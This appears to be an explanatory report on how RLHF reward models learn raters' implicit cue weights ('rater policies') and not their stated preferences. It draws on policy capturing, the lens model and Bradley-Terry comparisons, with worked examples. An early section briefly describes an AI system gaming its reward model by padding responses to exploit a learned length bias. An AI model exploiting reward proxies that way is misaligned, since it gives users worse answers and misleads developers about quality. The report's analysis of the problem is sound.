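# Learning reward models from how raters judge rather than from what they say they prefer

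## What is a rater's policy, and how does it differ from a stated preference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's opinions of their output. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of a condolence letter. They show people sample responses, collect their verdicts, and train a second model, called the reward model, on those verdicts. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would judge that response. Finally, the developers adjust the AI system so that its responses earn higher numbers.

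Raters are the people who supply the verdicts. We can learn what a rater values by asking her or by inferring it from what she rewards. These two methods do not always give the same answer, and a reward model trained on human labels depends almost entirely on what she rewards.

### Where a reward model gets its numbers

Major AI companies employ full-time teams of raters, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025), and ordinary users also supply labels when a chat service shows them two responses and they click the better one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, Lambert lists other sources of labels, including thumbs-up buttons and pages where people pick one image out of several. He estimates that a typical contract for professional data costs about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches. Buyers and vendors also agree on detailed instructions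 for the raters, which outsiders normally don't see, though OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

Most of the reward model's training data consists of a prompt and a pair of responses, one that the rater preferred and one that she rejected. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers often build the model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final output layer with one that returns a single number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. Raters never supply the reward itself, so the model has to infer it from their labels.

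Mistakes at this stage affect later stages of training. If raters favour long responses whatever they contain, the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores, because this helps it reproduce the raters' labels. The AI system is then trained on those scores and can raise them by writing more, possibly at lengths no rater ever saw. Stanford's *Glossary* lists this under Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

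Collecting more labels helps only with errors that cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each label is a noisy sample of one stable target, so enough labels together approximate the target. But averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident answer even when it is wrong. Reward models also do not copy their raters closely. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts the agreement between people and reward models in the literature of the time at roughly 60 to 75 per cent, though part of the shortfall is probably because raters disagree with one another.

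### A rater who says one thing and scores another

Suppose a rater fills in a survey before she starts work. She rates how much each quality of an AI response matters to her, from 0 to 100, and gives accuracy 95 and length 10. She then scores several hundred responses from 1 to 100. A researcher who analyzes her scores finds that, between responses to the same question with the same number of factual errors, each doubling of length adds about 12 points. Between responses of the same length, each error subtracts about 4. The responses range from 50 to 400 words, or three doublings, so length could change her score by about 36 points. None has more than two errors, so accuracy could change it by only about 8.

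Her survey answers are stated preferences, meaning what a person says she values in general or gives as a reason, whether on an importance scale or in written instructions to a chatbot. Her scores are observed judgements, meaning scores or choices that a rater gives to concrete items. Her rater policy is the rule that links the measurable features of a response, called cues, to the judgement she gives it. "Plus 12 per doubling, minus 4 per error" summarises that policy. The two numbers are cue weights, which measure how much her judgement changes, on average, when one cue changes and the others stay fixed.

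As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the notion of a policy comes from psychological research on judgement. Researchers in that field usually estimate the weights by regression. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the rule by which an AI system picks its output, but a rater policy belongs to the person who judges.

The example is invented but plausible. When Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, they found that the feature most strongly associated with the ratings was length, which did not appear in the accompanying survey.

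A rater's policy describes a regularity in her scores, which she may not follow deliberately or be able to report. Her survey answers can differ from it without being false. She may care about accuracy above all but miss most errors, so that errors lower her scores only slightly. Or she may take length as a sign that a response is thorough. In psychology's lens model, a judge cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from cues such as length. The survey in the example is about the quality, while the regression measures her use of the cue.

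"Policy" is also a safer word than the economists' "revealed preference", which suggests that a choice shows what the person wants. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls the difficulty of inferring wants from choices the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry logs what someone eats. He takes Doritos whenever they are available, so the software infers that he prefers them, although he would rather eat better and gives in to whatever is at hand. A policy estimated from his snacking would correctly describe what he does without establishing what he wants.

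### The word "stated"

Economists, roughly, call a preference stated when someone answers a question and revealed when someone acts. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) counts choices in counterfactual scenarios as stated, such as what people say they would do under a policy that no government has tried. By that definition, nearly everything a paid rater does is stated, since she will not have to live with the response she picks. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of economics lecture notes, accordingly calls the pairwise labels in RLHF "stated preferences". *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) separates what a user reports from what best explains the user's actual behaviour, and appears to count ratings and rankings as reports. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* treats thumbs up and down the same way, because people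 may grade what they think they should be grading. It counts acts such as closing the tab halfway through an answer as revealed preferences.

Other writers treat the same kind of label as revealed preference. *PARL* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the idea of revealed preference to justify asking for comparisons, since people often do not know what they prefer until they see examples. Chen and colleagues call survey ratings of importance stated preferences and treat scores for concrete responses as revealed ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise contrasts participants' self-reported importance scores with weights inferred from their judgements.

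This report uses the narrower definition from recent studies of AI feedback, in which a stated preference is a claim about what matters or a reason for a judgement. A click on the better of two responses is instead an observed judgement, even though the person clicking knows that somebody is asking. This usage loses a real distinction that economists draw, because "observed judgement" covers both a paid rater and a user who must act on the answer, and the rater has less at stake.

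### Two contrasts that cross

Scores and comparisons are two formats of evidence, and either can show what raters say they prefer or how they judge. The rater in the example can supply all four combinations.

| What the rater does | Source of evidence | Format | What a researcher can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accuracy 95 and length 10 on an importance scale | What she says | Score | Her stated priorities |
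| Says that accuracy matters more to her than length | What she says | Comparison | The order of her stated priorities |
| Scores a 400-word response 80 and a 100-word response 56 | How she judges | Score | Her policy, given many such scores |
| Picks the 400-word response over the 100-word one | How she judges | Pairwise comparison | Her policy, given many such choices |

Most RLHF data belong in the bottom row, because a pairwise label is an observed judgement just as a score is. If the rater scores the long response 24 points above the short one, she will probably also pick it in a side-by-side comparison. With enough of her picks, a researcher can estimate the weight she gives to length. So switching from scores to comparisons is not, by itself, a reason to expect labels that match her survey answers more closely.

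Some feedback contains both observed judgements and stated preferences. If a rater picks the long response and comments "more accurate", the pick is an observed judgement and the comment is a stated preference, and the two can conflict. Most datasets record only the pick. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that a comparison alone doesn't show why the rater preferred the response, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she was following her own taste or her view of the public good.

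### What training on judgements takes for granted

To turn labels into a training target, a developer has to infer what people want from how raters judged. Lambert and colleagues traced the premises behind that inference through the history of philosophy, economics and control engineering. They separate assumptions, which are explicit in some academic literature, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them.

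Their first assumption is that human preferences and goals exist, and their second is that all of them can be quantified and measured. The second idea is centuries old. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised readers to weigh goods and evils by their probability, and Jeremy Bentham later proposed measuring everything in life on one scale. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that seems to support the idea. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences change during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular.

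The remaining assumptions, that a higher reward means better behaviour and that an optimal solution exists, come from reinforcement learning. Both made sense in control engineering, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward and an engineer can define success as, say, minimum energy use, but nobody has such a definition for a good conversation.

Three of the six presumptions bear directly on raters. Developers presume that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values, that shifts in a person's preferences over time and context do no harm, and that one model can represent many people by aggregating their labels. The other three presumptions are more technical: that finite data are enough to reach an optimum, that the reward model contains no preferences beyond those in the data collected for it, and that the process extracts preferences uniformly.

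This argument from intellectual history shows where the premises came from and how poorly they suit language, but it does not measure how badly they fail. Later papers dispute particular premises. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the first, arguing that people often give answers without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot. On aggregation, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that pooled comparisons recover a neutral "human preference", because the single score they yield depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and on the label model and loss function they chose.

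Estimating a rater's policy requires weaker assumptions than estimating the rater's preferences. The judgements must vary with the cues in some regular way, but the rater need not have a utility function or even a settled view. A developer who then trains an AI system to satisfy the estimate is making the stronger assumptions again.

### Where each kind of evidence ends up

AI products already use both stated preferences and judgements. Chen and colleagues note that settings pages and custom instructions prompt users to describe what they want in broad terms such as "accurate" or "concise". Written rubrics, which list the criteria for grading a response, are also statements of preference, as are constitutions, which are sets of written principles that an AI model applies when it compares responses in place of a human rater. Reward models trained on human labels learn from judgements.

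A rater's policy and her stated preference can lead a system to favor different responses. Suppose one response has 100 words and no errors, and another has 400 words and one error. A rubric based on the rater's survey answers favors the short response. Under her policy, the long response gains 24 points for its extra length and loses 4 for the error, so it scores 20 points higher. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) formally records such conflicts. For any pair of responses, one function gives the response an annotator prefers, and another gives the response that better fits a particular principle, such as "don't help with illegal activities".

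How much the difference between stated preferences and actual judgements matters will vary with the task. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared the two sources in an experiment on risk preferences. An AI agent that worked from participants' written instructions matched 71 per cent of their choices, and one that worked from their observed choices matched 74 per cent. As few as two well-selected choices could predict as much as the instructions did. The gap of three percentage points is small, but a choice between risks has few features, while a page of text has many on which a person's statements and judgements can differ.

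Human labels also involve stated preferences, because paid raters work under instructions from the company that buys the data. Lambert and colleagues ask whether these raters follow the instructions or their own values, which cannot be determined from the labels alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders cannot measure whether a finished model follows the specification given to its raters.

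## How is a rater's policy estimated from judgements?

Researchers estimate a rater's policy with a method called policy capturing. They have her judge many cases that differ in their cues, then use regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce her judgements. They don't need to ask her what matters to her. The method has origins in both the psychology of perception and a US Air Force personnel laboratory.

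### Where the method comes from

In the late 1920s and 1930s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive properties they can't sense directly, such as how far away an object is. A person has to infer these properties from fallible cues, such as the image on her retina. The lens model places the cues in the middle, like a lens, with lines joining them to her judgement on one side and to the criterion, the true property being judged, on the other. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit Heider with the original analogy and Brunswik with making it measurable. A researcher can use the model to compare how well each cue predicts the criterion with how heavily the person relies on it.

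Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the model from perception to clinical judgement in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes his study, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their Rorschach inkblot tests. Hammond fitted a regression to each psychologist's estimates for 39 of the patients, with four scores from the test as cues, and used it to predict the same psychologist's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predictions and the psychologists' estimates was 0.85, even though some of the psychologists relied on cues that did not predict IQ.

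The name came from Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s. The Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022) reprints the recollections of Joe Ward, who worked there. Ward and his colleagues wanted to assign people to jobs in a way that maximised the total value to the Air Force, but everyone told them that nobody knew the value of each person in each job. They replied that if that were true, the Air Force could dismiss its counsellors and assign people at random. Since the counsellors were probably achieving something, the team fitted regressions to their decisions and used the predictions to fill in the missing values, much as developers do when they train a reward model.

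Some of Brunswik's followers disliked the term "policy capturing". In a message that the Society reprints, Tom Stewart objects that it applies regression to judgements and generally leaves out the criterion. He reserves "judgment analysis" for studies that analyse both. The older name remained in use, however. In 2002 Karren and Barringer, and separately Aiman-Smith and colleagues, published guides to policy capturing for organisational researchers, and Chen and colleagues cite both guides in their work on ratings of AI responses.

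### The steps of a study

Dhami and Mumpower illustrate the method with Dhami and Ayton's 2001 study of bail decisions. Dhami and Ayton read the research literature and the legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched bail hearings, then chose nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. They wrote 41 hypothetical cases in which those cues varied and other facts, such as the length of the adjournment, stayed the same. Eighty-one British judges decided every case by post.

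Seven of the 41 cases were repeats, which showed whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. Another seven were held out to test the finished model. That left 27 cases for estimating nine cue weights, or three cases per weight. After deciding the cases, the judges ranked the cues by importance, so the researchers could compare the judges' stated priorities with their estimated policies.

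The analysis fits a separate equation for each person:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Regression models a rater's judgement, Y, as a weighted sum of cue values, X, plus an error, e, that the cues leave unexplained. Each b is a cue's weight, and regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in a rater's judgements that the weighted cues reproduce.

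A good fit to the cases used for fitting is weak evidence for a model, because the weights have adapted to chance features of those cases. Beckstead (2007) argues in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* that the true test is whether the model predicts judgements on new cases. Dhami and Ayton held some cases back for this reason.

### Eight responses and three cues

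Suppose a rater scores eight responses to the same question on a scale of 1 to 100. Each response is accurate or inaccurate, long or short, and hedged (full of phrases such as "it may be that") or unhedged, and the eight cover every combination once. A researcher codes the first state of each pair as +1 and the second as −1.

| Accurate (A) | Long (L) | Hedged (H) | Her score | Fitted score | Difference |
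|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 68 | 66 | 2 |
| + | + | − | 67 | 69.5 | −2.5 |
| + | − | + | 50 | 50.5 | −0.5 |
| + | − | − | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| − | + | + | 45 | 46 | −1 |
| − | + | − | 51 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| − | − | + | 30 | 30.5 | −0.5 |
| − | − | − | 34 | 34 | 0 |

In a set as balanced as this one, the weights need no software. Her mean score is 50. The accurate responses average 60 and the inaccurate ones 40, and half of that gap gives accuracy a weight of 10. Long responses average 57.75 and short ones 42.25, so length gets 7.75. Hedged responses average 48.25 and unhedged ones 51.75, so hedging gets −1.75. Her policy is therefore:

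fitted score = 50 + 10A + 7.75L − 1.75H

Going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units, so an accurate response scores 20 points higher than an inaccurate one, and a long response scores 15.5 points higher than a short one. The squared deviations of her scores from their mean add up to 1,320, and the squares of the differences in the last column add up to 15. R² is therefore 1 − 15/1,320, or about 0.99.

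Suppose that before scoring, the rater divided 100 points among the three qualities by importance, giving accuracy 60, length 10 and hedging 30. To compare these points with the weights estimated from her scores, the researcher ignores the weights' signs and divides each weight by their sum, 19.5.

| Cue | Stated importance | Share of the summed weights | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
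| Accurate | 60% | 51% | 61% |
| Long | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Hedged | 30% | 9% | 2% |

She says that hedging matters three times as much as length, but in her scores length counts for more than four times as much as hedging. The last column gives each cue's share of the explained variation in her scores, which in a balanced set is proportional to the square of the cue's weight. Her stated figure for accuracy is almost exactly right on that index and nine points too high on the other. The choice of index can therefore affect how well a rater seems to know her own policy, although here she clearly misjudges length on both. Percentages also don't show whether a cue raises or lowers the score, so she may have meant that hedging is a virtue, even though she marks it down slightly.

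With only eight cases, the researcher can test the policy by leaving out one response at a time, refitting the weights on the other seven, and predicting the missing score. These predictions are off by 2.25 points on average, twice the average error in the table. That is still very accurate, but real raters are much less regular.

### The lens model equation

A researcher who also knows the criterion can ask how good the rater's judgements are, and why. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the standard method, which uses two regressions. One predicts the person's judgements from the cues, as above, and the other predicts the criterion from the same cues. Each regression splits its target into a fitted part and a leftover part. Because both use the same cues, the fitted part of one cannot correlate with the leftover part of the other. Judgement and criterion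 can therefore agree only through their fitted parts or through their leftovers, and the lens model equation adds up the two:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its fitted part, and measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgements and their fitted part, and measures how closely the person keeps to her own estimated policy.
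- G is the correlation between the two fitted parts. It is high when she weights the cues much as the world does.
- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It rises above zero if she makes good use of a cue that the researcher left out, or of a relationship that is not a straight line.

The square roots measure how much the cues leave unexplained. If the cues predict the criterion perfectly, Rₑ is 1 and the second term is zero.

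Suppose someone could measure how useful each of the eight responses really was, and usefulness depended on accuracy, length and hedging with weights of 6, 1 and 3. Let Rₑ be 0.8 and C be zero. The rater's weights of 10, 7.75 and −1.75 give a G of about 0.72, and her Rₛ is 0.994, so her achievement is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.994, or about 0.57. That is close to the average of 0.55 that Karelaia and Hogarth found across 259 judgement tasks. She applies her policy almost perfectly, but the policy itself lowers her accuracy. If she had weighted the cues in the right proportions, she would have reached about 0.80.

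In reward modelling, developers can usually estimate only the rater's side of this equation. They can calculate Rₛ from her scores and the coded cues, but G, Rₑ, C and rₐ all require a criterion, and nobody has an independent measurement of how good a condolence letter is. Psychologists call this a single-system design. Dhami and Mumpower report that it is the most widely used version of the lens model. They note that a criterion may be missing because no definitive answer exists, collecting one would be unethical or illegal, it arrives too late, or the cases are hypothetical. Bail decisions had no criterion in Dhami and Ayton's study either.

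Researchers sometimes use expert judgements in place of the criterion. The result then measures how far the rater agrees with the experts, who may share her mistakes. Some qualities do have a real criterion. For example, a fact-checker can count errors, so a developer could model how the cues relate to accuracy, though not to other qualities. But for most of what RLHF is used for, a high Rₛ shows only that a rater's scores follow her cues closely. A rater who consistently rewards padding would also have a high Rₛ.

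### Correlated and omitted cues

The eight responses were easy to analyse because accuracy and length varied independently. If we keep only the two accurate long responses and the two inaccurate short ones, accuracy and length vary together. The first pair averages 67.5 and the second 32. Half the gap, 17.75, is the weight of accuracy plus the weight of length, and no analysis of these four scores can separate the two weights. A policy with a weight of 17.75 for accuracy and 0 for length fits the scores exactly as well as the reverse.

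Real cues seldom coincide completely, but partial overlap still makes the weights less certain. The standard error of a weight, which measures its likely sampling error, is:

SE(bᵢ) = (sd of Y / sd of Xᵢ) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − Rᵢ²)(m − k − 1))]

Here m is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and Rᵢ² is the share of the variation in cue i that the other cues predict. If length and formatting correlate at 0.9 and no other pair of cues is correlated, the standard error of each of their weights is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

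Correlation between cues also affects some measures of their importance. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) estimated the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The simple correlations and the standardised weights changed significantly, but the raw weights, in points of judgement per unit of cue, did not. With only 14 people, the study could have missed small changes, but its result is still a good reason to prefer raw weights when a researcher wants to apply a policy to responses with a different mix of cues.

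Leaving a cue out is more dangerous than including one that overlaps. If the researcher had not coded length, the effect would depend on which responses the rater saw. With all eight, the estimated weight on accuracy would stay at 10 and R² would fall to 0.62, a sign that something is missing. With the four overlapping responses, the estimated weight on accuracy would rise to 17.75, the sum of the weights on both cues, and R² would stay near 1. In general, the estimated weight on a cue equals its true weight plus the omitted cue's weight multiplied by the slope of the omitted cue on the included one. If length and accuracy correlated at 0.5 in an evenly split set of responses, the estimated weight on accuracy would be 10 + 0.5 × 7.75, or about 13.9.

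This error is easy to make with AI responses, because the rater gets no list of cues and chooses for herself what to notice in the text. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the average C was 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied the cue values and 0.13 in tasks where people had to work them out. They take the difference as a sign that people were using information the investigators had left out. They could detect this only because their studies had a criterion. A developer who has only scores must look for other signs, such as large residuals that recur when the same rater sees the same response again.

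### Too few cases

With few judgements per cue, a weight can look like zero when it is not. In the eight-case example, the standard error of each weight is about 0.68, so the estimate for hedging is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. With so few cases, the usual 5 per cent test requires at least 2.8. A researcher who counts only significant weights would report that this rater ignores hedging. If the rater scored eight more responses in the same way, the weight for hedging would be significant.

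Beckstead shows how much this practice can distort a study. Seven expert livestock judges rated breeding pigs on 11 cues, once from 128 designed descriptions and once from photographs, which gave only 16 judgements per judge. Significance tests indicated that the judges used an average of 10.1 cues on the descriptions and 0.9 on the photographs. The original researchers concluded that the experts used far less information when cues occurred in natural combinations. Beckstead compared effect sizes instead and found that the effect was larger in the photographs for 35 of the 77 pairings of judge and cue. Most of the apparent difference could come from the number of cases. In another example, with 6 cues and 30 cases, he calculated that a test would detect a weight of the observed size only 42 per cent of the time.

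More cases reduce this sampling error, but they also tire the rater. It is harder to say how much data a researcher needs when raters contradict themselves. *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported whether their judges gave the same answers twice.

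### Rules that are not weighted sums

The regression equation assumes that each cue adds the same number of points whatever the other cues are. But a rater may give 80 to a response that is both accurate and long, and 40 to everything else. Psychologists call such a rule configural, because the effect of one cue depends on another. A regression on the separate cues gives accuracy and length weights of 10 each, which implies that length always adds 20 points, but it actually adds 40 to an accurate response and nothing to an inaccurate one.

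The remedy is to add the product of the two cues as another term. In this case the product gets a weight of 10 and the model fits exactly. For the rater in the eight-case table, every product of two cues has a weight below 1, so the simple sum is a fair summary of her scores. But twelve cues form 66 pairs, and few raters make enough judgements to estimate a weight for each. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when a policy is not additive, the importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to assess.

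Curved relationships between a feature and the rating cause a similar problem. If a rater gives 80 to a 200-word response but 60 to responses of 50 and 400 words, a study that uses only the two extreme lengths will find a weight of zero for length.

Weighted sums predict most people's judgements well, and in 1964 Hammond and his colleagues took this as evidence that clinicians' thinking was nearly identical to multiple regression. Hammond later called his emphasis on regression a sin. Other researchers have since fitted the same kinds of judgements with much simpler rules, some of which use a single cue, so a good fit does not show how a person reached an answer. The assumed rule also affects how well the weights predict later choices. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates for Predicting Job Choice*, Slaughter, Richard and Martin (2006) derived people's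 weights on 14 features of a job, either from their judgements or by asking them directly, and used the weights to predict choices among hypothetical offers three weeks later. Weights derived from judgements predicted better under a rule in which a strength cannot make up for a weakness, while stated weights predicted better under a rule in which it can.

### Cues the rater does not perceive

Even a perfectly estimated weight applies to the cue the researcher measured, which may not be what the rater noticed. For example, the regression cannot distinguish a rater who misses factual errors from one who notices them but does not mind.

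Chen and colleagues address this in their study of PRISM by measuring the same quality in several ways. They first use 12 features that a program can compute from the text, seven of them designed to match qualities named in the survey. They then build a "lens composite" for each quality, a weighted sum of all 12 features with weights chosen to predict how participants rated responses on that quality. The composite for "factual" may therefore give weight to length, if people take long responses to be more factual. The last measure uses other participants' ratings of the AI model that wrote the response instead of text features. It comes closest to perception, but it describes a model's average response, so it cannot distinguish between responses from the same model. To estimate a policy over perceived qualities directly, a developer would have to ask raters how accurate or clear each response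 seemed, but a rater who likes a response may rate it highly on every quality.

### Designed cases and natural ones

Much of this trouble comes from the choice of cases. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample them from the environment in which people judge, keeping the natural correlations between cues. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains that natural cases cluster around average values, and that when two cues correlate positively, most cases are high on both or low on both. Researchers can learn little from such cases about which cue the rater weights more. The informative cases are high on one cue and low on the other, and a small natural sample may have none.

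A designed set supplies them, but it can also include absurd cases. In McClelland's example of graduate admissions, the most informative applicants would have a perfect test score and a grade average of zero, or the lowest test score and perfect grades. For AI responses, a full set of combinations might include a ten-word answer with five headings. Experts dismiss such cases and judge them arbitrarily. As a compromise, McClelland suggests limiting designs to plausible cases, or adding a few unusual but believable ones to a natural sample. Mahajan and co-authors (1991) developed a way to make the cues as independent as possible while excluding unrealistic combinations.

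People may judge a simplified case differently from a real one, even when it combines cues realistically. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 real résumés or profiles that listed the corresponding cues. With the profiles, the regressions explained more of the variation in judgements and the recruiters agreed more with one another. But the recruiters also used the cues differently, so estimates from the profiles would have been a poor guide to how they judged résumés.

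Most reward-model data are of the natural kind, because raters see whatever the AI systems happened to write. Chen and colleagues remove one source of confusion by comparing only responses to the same prompt, so that an easy question cannot make its answers look good. The features of those responses still vary together. A developer could edit the responses to separate these features, but it is hard to double the length of an answer without changing what it says.

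### Estimating many raters at once

Fitting a separate regression for each rater requires many judgements per rater, and most raters of AI responses give few. PRISM has 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 people, an average of 21 each. Comparing responses only within a conversation reduces this to about 15 independent comparisons per person, from which to estimate weights on 12 features. There is plenty of data to fit one model to everybody's judgements, but this requires assuming that all raters have the same weights.

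Random-slope models are a compromise between the two. Each rater has her own weight on each cue, and the model treats these weights as draws from a distribution with an average and a spread, both of which it estimates from all raters together. A rater's estimated weight then lies between what her own judgements suggest and the group average:

estimate = w × (her own weight) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

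τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across raters, and SE is the standard error of her own weight. Suppose the average weight on length is 4 and τ is 3. The rater in the eight-case example has a weight of 7.75 with a standard error of 0.68, so w is 0.95 and her estimate barely moves, to about 7.6. If her scores had been so erratic that the standard error was 3, w would be 0.5 and the estimate would be about 5.9.

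There are several ways to fit such models. In *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments (SEMWISE)*, Weijters and Baumgartner (2019) propose using structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions together. Chen and colleagues used variance-component models to separate stable differences between people's weights from differences that change with the occasion. They found that participants differed stably in the weight they gave to several features, especially length, but that a median of six conversations was too few to estimate any one person's weights well.

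A developer can know that raters differ, and roughly by how much, without knowing how any particular rater differs. Averaging across raters makes the estimates more accurate overall but less accurate for unusual raters. For example, a rater who dislikes long responses but has scored only a few will get an estimated weight on length close to that of raters who like them.

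## Does it matter whether raters score responses or compare them?

The rater in the eight-case example scored each response, but most reward-model data come from raters picking between two responses. Scores and picks leave different things undetermined, and people may weigh cues differently when they score than when they compare.

### The two training objectives

A reward model trained on scores minimises squared error, as the regressions in policy capturing do:

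loss = (r − s)²

Here r is the number the model gives a response, and s is the rater's score.

A comparison supplies no target number, so developers need a rule that links two rewards to a pick. They usually take it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes theirs as the most common basis for training reward models. In the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive strength p, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

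P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Strengths must be positive, but a reward can be any number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore writes each strength as p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual picks most probable, which means minimising:

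loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.19 if the chosen response's reward is 1.55 higher than the other's, and 1.74 if it is 1.55 lower. Training on a pair raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the other's. The gradient on each reward is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the wrong pick, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little effect.

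### Estimating a policy from picks

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of cues. The constant b₀ appears in both rewards and cancels when we subtract one from the other:

r_A − r_B = b₁(X₁A − X₁B) + b₂(X₂A − X₂B) + … + bₖ(XₖA − XₖB)

Putting this difference inside σ gives logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the differences between the two responses' cues as inputs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this version to Springall's 1973 work. Policy capturing therefore works on comparisons as well as scores.

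To predict the picks of the rater in the eight-case example, we also need to know how erratic her choices are. Suppose they have a logistic scale of 10 points, so we divide any difference in fitted scores by 10 before applying σ. If two responses are equally hedged, an accurate long one leads an accurate short one by 15.5 points, so she picks it with probability σ(1.55), or about 0.82. An accurate short one leads an inaccurate long one by 20 − 15.5 = 4.5 points, so she picks it with probability σ(0.45), or about 0.61. With enough of her picks, logistic regression would recover weights of about 1 for accuracy, 0.775 for length and −0.175 for hedging, which are her old weights divided by 10.

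Practical reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but they still depend on the features of the responses. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard study used more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 AI models, so it could estimate each model's strength directly. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model can estimate that response's strength only by using what it has learned from other responses with similar features.

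Sun and colleagues also show one way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and that the difference between an annotator's errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.82 can mean that 82 per cent of raters always prefer the long response, or that one rater picks it 82 per cent of the time. Picks pooled from many raters, with one label per pair, do not distinguish these cases.

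### What each kind of label leaves undetermined

Scores show how much better a rater finds one response than another, but they also depend on how she uses the scale. Suppose a second rater has this policy:

fitted score = 70 + 5A + 3.875L − 0.875H

Two raters can trade accuracy against length in the same way even though one gives higher scores and uses half as much of the scale. If a developer pools their raw scores and the more generous rater happened to see more of the long responses, the estimated weight on length will be too high. Subtracting each rater's average removes the difference in generosity. Stretching the generous rater's scores to match the other's range would make their weights equal, but the developer couldn't tell whether this had corrected a habit of using less of the scale or erased a real difference in how much the two raters care about accuracy and length.

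Comparisons avoid the first problem because a generous rater or an easy prompt would raise both responses' scores equally. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted pick unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell from the labels whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

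Asking raters to compare responses to different prompts would provide that information. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar to each other. But they used existing reward models in place of human raters, who may find it hard to say whether a sonnet is better than an explanation of tax law.

Comparisons also mix strength of preference with noise, because they determine only the ratio of a weight to the logistic scale. A rater who cares half as much as another about every cue and is half as erratic makes each choice with the same probability. The first rater's scores were much steadier than a scale of 10 implies. A scale of about 1.5 points would match their scatter, and at that scale she would almost never choose a short response over an equally accurate long one.

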